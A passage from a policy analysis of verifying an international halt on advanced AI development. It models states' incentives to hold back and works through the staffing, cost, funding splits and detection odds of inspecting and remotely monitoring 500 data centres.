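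A government also has to believe in the danger before it has a reason to monitor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop AI development. They argue that leaders will sign only once they understand the risk, and by then will want to monitor. This is plausible for the founders, but Scher and colleagues also expect to bring in reluctant states by offering access to AI infrastructure, or through economic sanctions if necessary. A government that joins to get chips has no more reason to look for a secret project abroad than it had before joining.

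A worried government may also keep quiet about what it finds. It might value its alliance with a state that is breaking the rules more than enforcement, or fear that a report would expose its spies. The later agreement addresses the fear of exposure by requiring the technical body to protect the intelligence it receives. It has no remedy for governments that shield allies, because no state has a general duty to pass on what it knows about outsiders.

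The claim is therefore strongest for the United States and China monitoring each other. Each gains a great deal from knowing what its main rival is doing, and neither would want to rely on anyone else's reports. The claim is weakest for monitoring countries that no particular state worries about. Such countries still matter. The authors estimate that if the two powers stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

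### How much enforcement would be needed?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, because it would risk a war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. Governments that understood this would prefer that nobody raced. The paper treats their situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. An agreement would then depend mainly on verification and need little enforcement.

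Whether a state holds back can depend on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Suppose a state gets 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 0 if it holds back while its rival races, and 3 if it races alone. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its average payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 0.5. Inspectors who raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore make holding back the better choice, without anyone threatening punishment.

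Now suppose the state believes that it could control superintelligence, and so values racing alone at 5. Racing is then worth 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more than holding back. Better verification alone won't persuade the state to hold back. It will hold back only if it expects a penalty of more than 1 for racing.

The disagreement is therefore largely about what governments believe. Trump's remark that whoever wins the race wins suggests he believes in the higher payoff, though he was talking to reporters and may not have been giving a considered estimate. Scher and colleagues agree with Katzke and Futerman that a race would be bad for everyone, including the winner. They still want stronger enforcement, because one government that mistakenly thinks it would benefit could endanger all the others. This is a good reason to have penalties available, but they might be needed against only a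 few states.

Even in a trust dilemma, somebody has to pay for verification. Two rivals will probably each pay to inspect the other, but if 150 states all want assurance about one another, each can leave the others to pay for it. Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that punishment matters less, but states could still free-ride on the inspectors' budget.

### An inspectorate for 500 data centres

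An example with invented figures illustrates how large that budget might be. Suppose an agreement covers 500 data centres, inspectors visit each one every month, and each visit takes six inspector-days (three people for two days, for example). That makes 500 × 12 × 6, or 36,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector can spend 120 days a year on site, the organisation needs 300 inspectors.

Judging by existing inspectorates, 120 days in the field per inspector each year seems optimistic. The IAEA's roughly 280 nuclear inspectors spend about 14,000 days a year in the field. That is an average of 50 days each, because they also prepare visits, write reports and train. At that rate the AI organisation would need 720 inspectors instead of 300. It would make 6,000 visits a year, about twice as many as the IAEA. The OPCW, with around 500 staff in total, planned 241 inspections of chemical plants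 a year before the pandemic.

If each inspector has two support staff, such as analysts, technicians or interpreters, 300 inspectors bring the total staff to 900. At $200,000 per person, they would cost $180 million a year. Travel at $1,000 per inspector-day adds $36 million and equipment adds $24 million, for a total of $240 million. With 720 inspectors, the total would be $492 million. The lower total is of the same order of magnitude as the IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification, which is roughly €150 million.

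Either sum is small by the standards of the AI industry. At the 2025 price, $240 million would buy about 7,700 H100s, while the largest data centres have computing power equal to more than 100,000. A government that hosted several such data centres could hardly claim to be unable to pay its share. The AI development that each country gives up under the agreement is a much larger sacrifice, but it isn't counted in any country's assessment.

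The table compares ways to divide the $240 million. The UN-style shares are the regular-budget rates for 2025 to 2027, with their 22 per cent ceiling, and assume that every UN member joins. The shares based on computing power assume that the United States has 70 per cent of it, China 15 and everyone else 15. The last two columns show what happens if the United States stops paying, assuming that visits fall in proportion and that each visit independently has a 0.1 chance of catching a violation.

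| Division of the bill | US pays | China pays | Others pay | Left if the US stops | Visits per site each year | Chance of catching a violation within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally between two states | $120m | $120m | – | $120m | 6 | 0.47 |
| Capped UN-style scale | $53m | $48m | $139m | $187m | 9.4 | 0.63 |
| Share of computing power | $168m | $36m | $36m | $72m | 3.6 | 0.32 |

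With full funding, each site gets 12 visits and the chance of detecting a violation is 0.72, above the 0.5 needed to deter a violator whose gain equals the penalty. Of the three scales, only the capped one keeps the chance above 0.5 after the United States stops paying. This is the clearest advantage of spreading the cost over many states, but it requires more governments to agree on the budget and pay on time.

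An equal split has the opposite problem, because either state could halve the inspectorate's budget by withholding its payment. The later agreement doesn't require an equal split, since the Council chooses its own scale of contributions, but any division between two payers leaves the organisation dependent on both. A budget crisis would do less damage under that agreement than you would expect from the table, because American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence officers would do much of the work on their own governments' payrolls and could continue even if the common budget ran out.

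Charging states by computing power puts the cost on the countries that create most of the inspection work, as the chemical weapons treaty does by charging states with stockpiles. It also gives them a reason to declare fewer chips, but a weak one. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s (also an invented figure), the charge would be $24 a year on a chip that costs about $31,000. The more serious weakness is that the formula depends on one payer, the United States. If it stopped paying, it might also stop admitting inspectors, and most of the sites would probably be on its territory.

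Full funding may still not deter a breach. If a government thinks a breach is worth 19 times the penalty, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.95, which takes 29 visits a year to each site, or 87,000 inspector-days in all. A state that expects superintelligence to make it dominant could value a breach at more than 19 times the penalty.

### What monthly visits would miss

The time between visits is a more basic weakness. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in a little over a day. If its operators did this the week after a monthly inspection, they would have weeks to hide the evidence. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on records that the operators could not alter.

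Both drafts therefore call for continuous verification at declared sites. One way is to station inspectors there, as the US nuclear regulator does with two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Two at each of 500 data centres would require 1,000 inspectors. Keeping one on duty around the clock would take about five per site, allowing for shifts and holidays, or 2,500 in total.

The alternative is remote monitoring, which the IAEA already uses extensively. The later draft quotes IAEA figures of over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. In a data centre, similar devices could record power use, heat, network traffic and the movement of chips. Slow cables between chips would also help, because training a model needs much faster connections than running one.

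Suppose such devices reduce the number of visits needed to four a year. The work falls to 12,000 inspector-days, or 100 inspectors at 120 days each, with 200 support staff. Another 100 analysts watch the data, bringing the staff to 400 and the payroll to $80 million. Travel costs $12 million and ordinary equipment still costs $24 million. If the monitoring devices cost $100,000 a year at each site, they add $50 million. The total is $166 million, or 31 per cent less than before, for a third as many visits. The main benefit is continuous coverage, which monthly visits could not provide.

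Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get around the remote monitoring available today, so they want inspectors to stay on site, or the chips switched off, until it improves. They cite an estimate that developing good security mechanisms inside the chips would take two to five years. They hope engineers could fit these mechanisms to existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

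One or two capable states could develop the devices for everyone, so the others have reason to wait for a working design. The later agreement has the technical body lead development and commits parties to support it, but does not specify how much they must contribute. China and the United States would be unlikely to trust each other's sealed devices, which may persuade both to pay for a design that each can examine.

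States would also need fewer inspectors if they put their chips in fewer places. In the example, each data centre that closes saves 72 inspector-days and about $480,000 a year. The country that moves the chips bears the cost, but all the paying members share the saving, so it will probably move fewer chips than it should. Both drafts address this by letting the inspecting body require further consolidation.

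Remote monitoring would make the system less sensitive to a missed payment, since cameras keep recording for a while after the money stops. But the calculated detection chances hold only if checks fail independently. If all 500 sites use the same camera and someone finds a way to fool it, every site becomes vulnerable at once, and the four remaining visits may be the only chance to notice.
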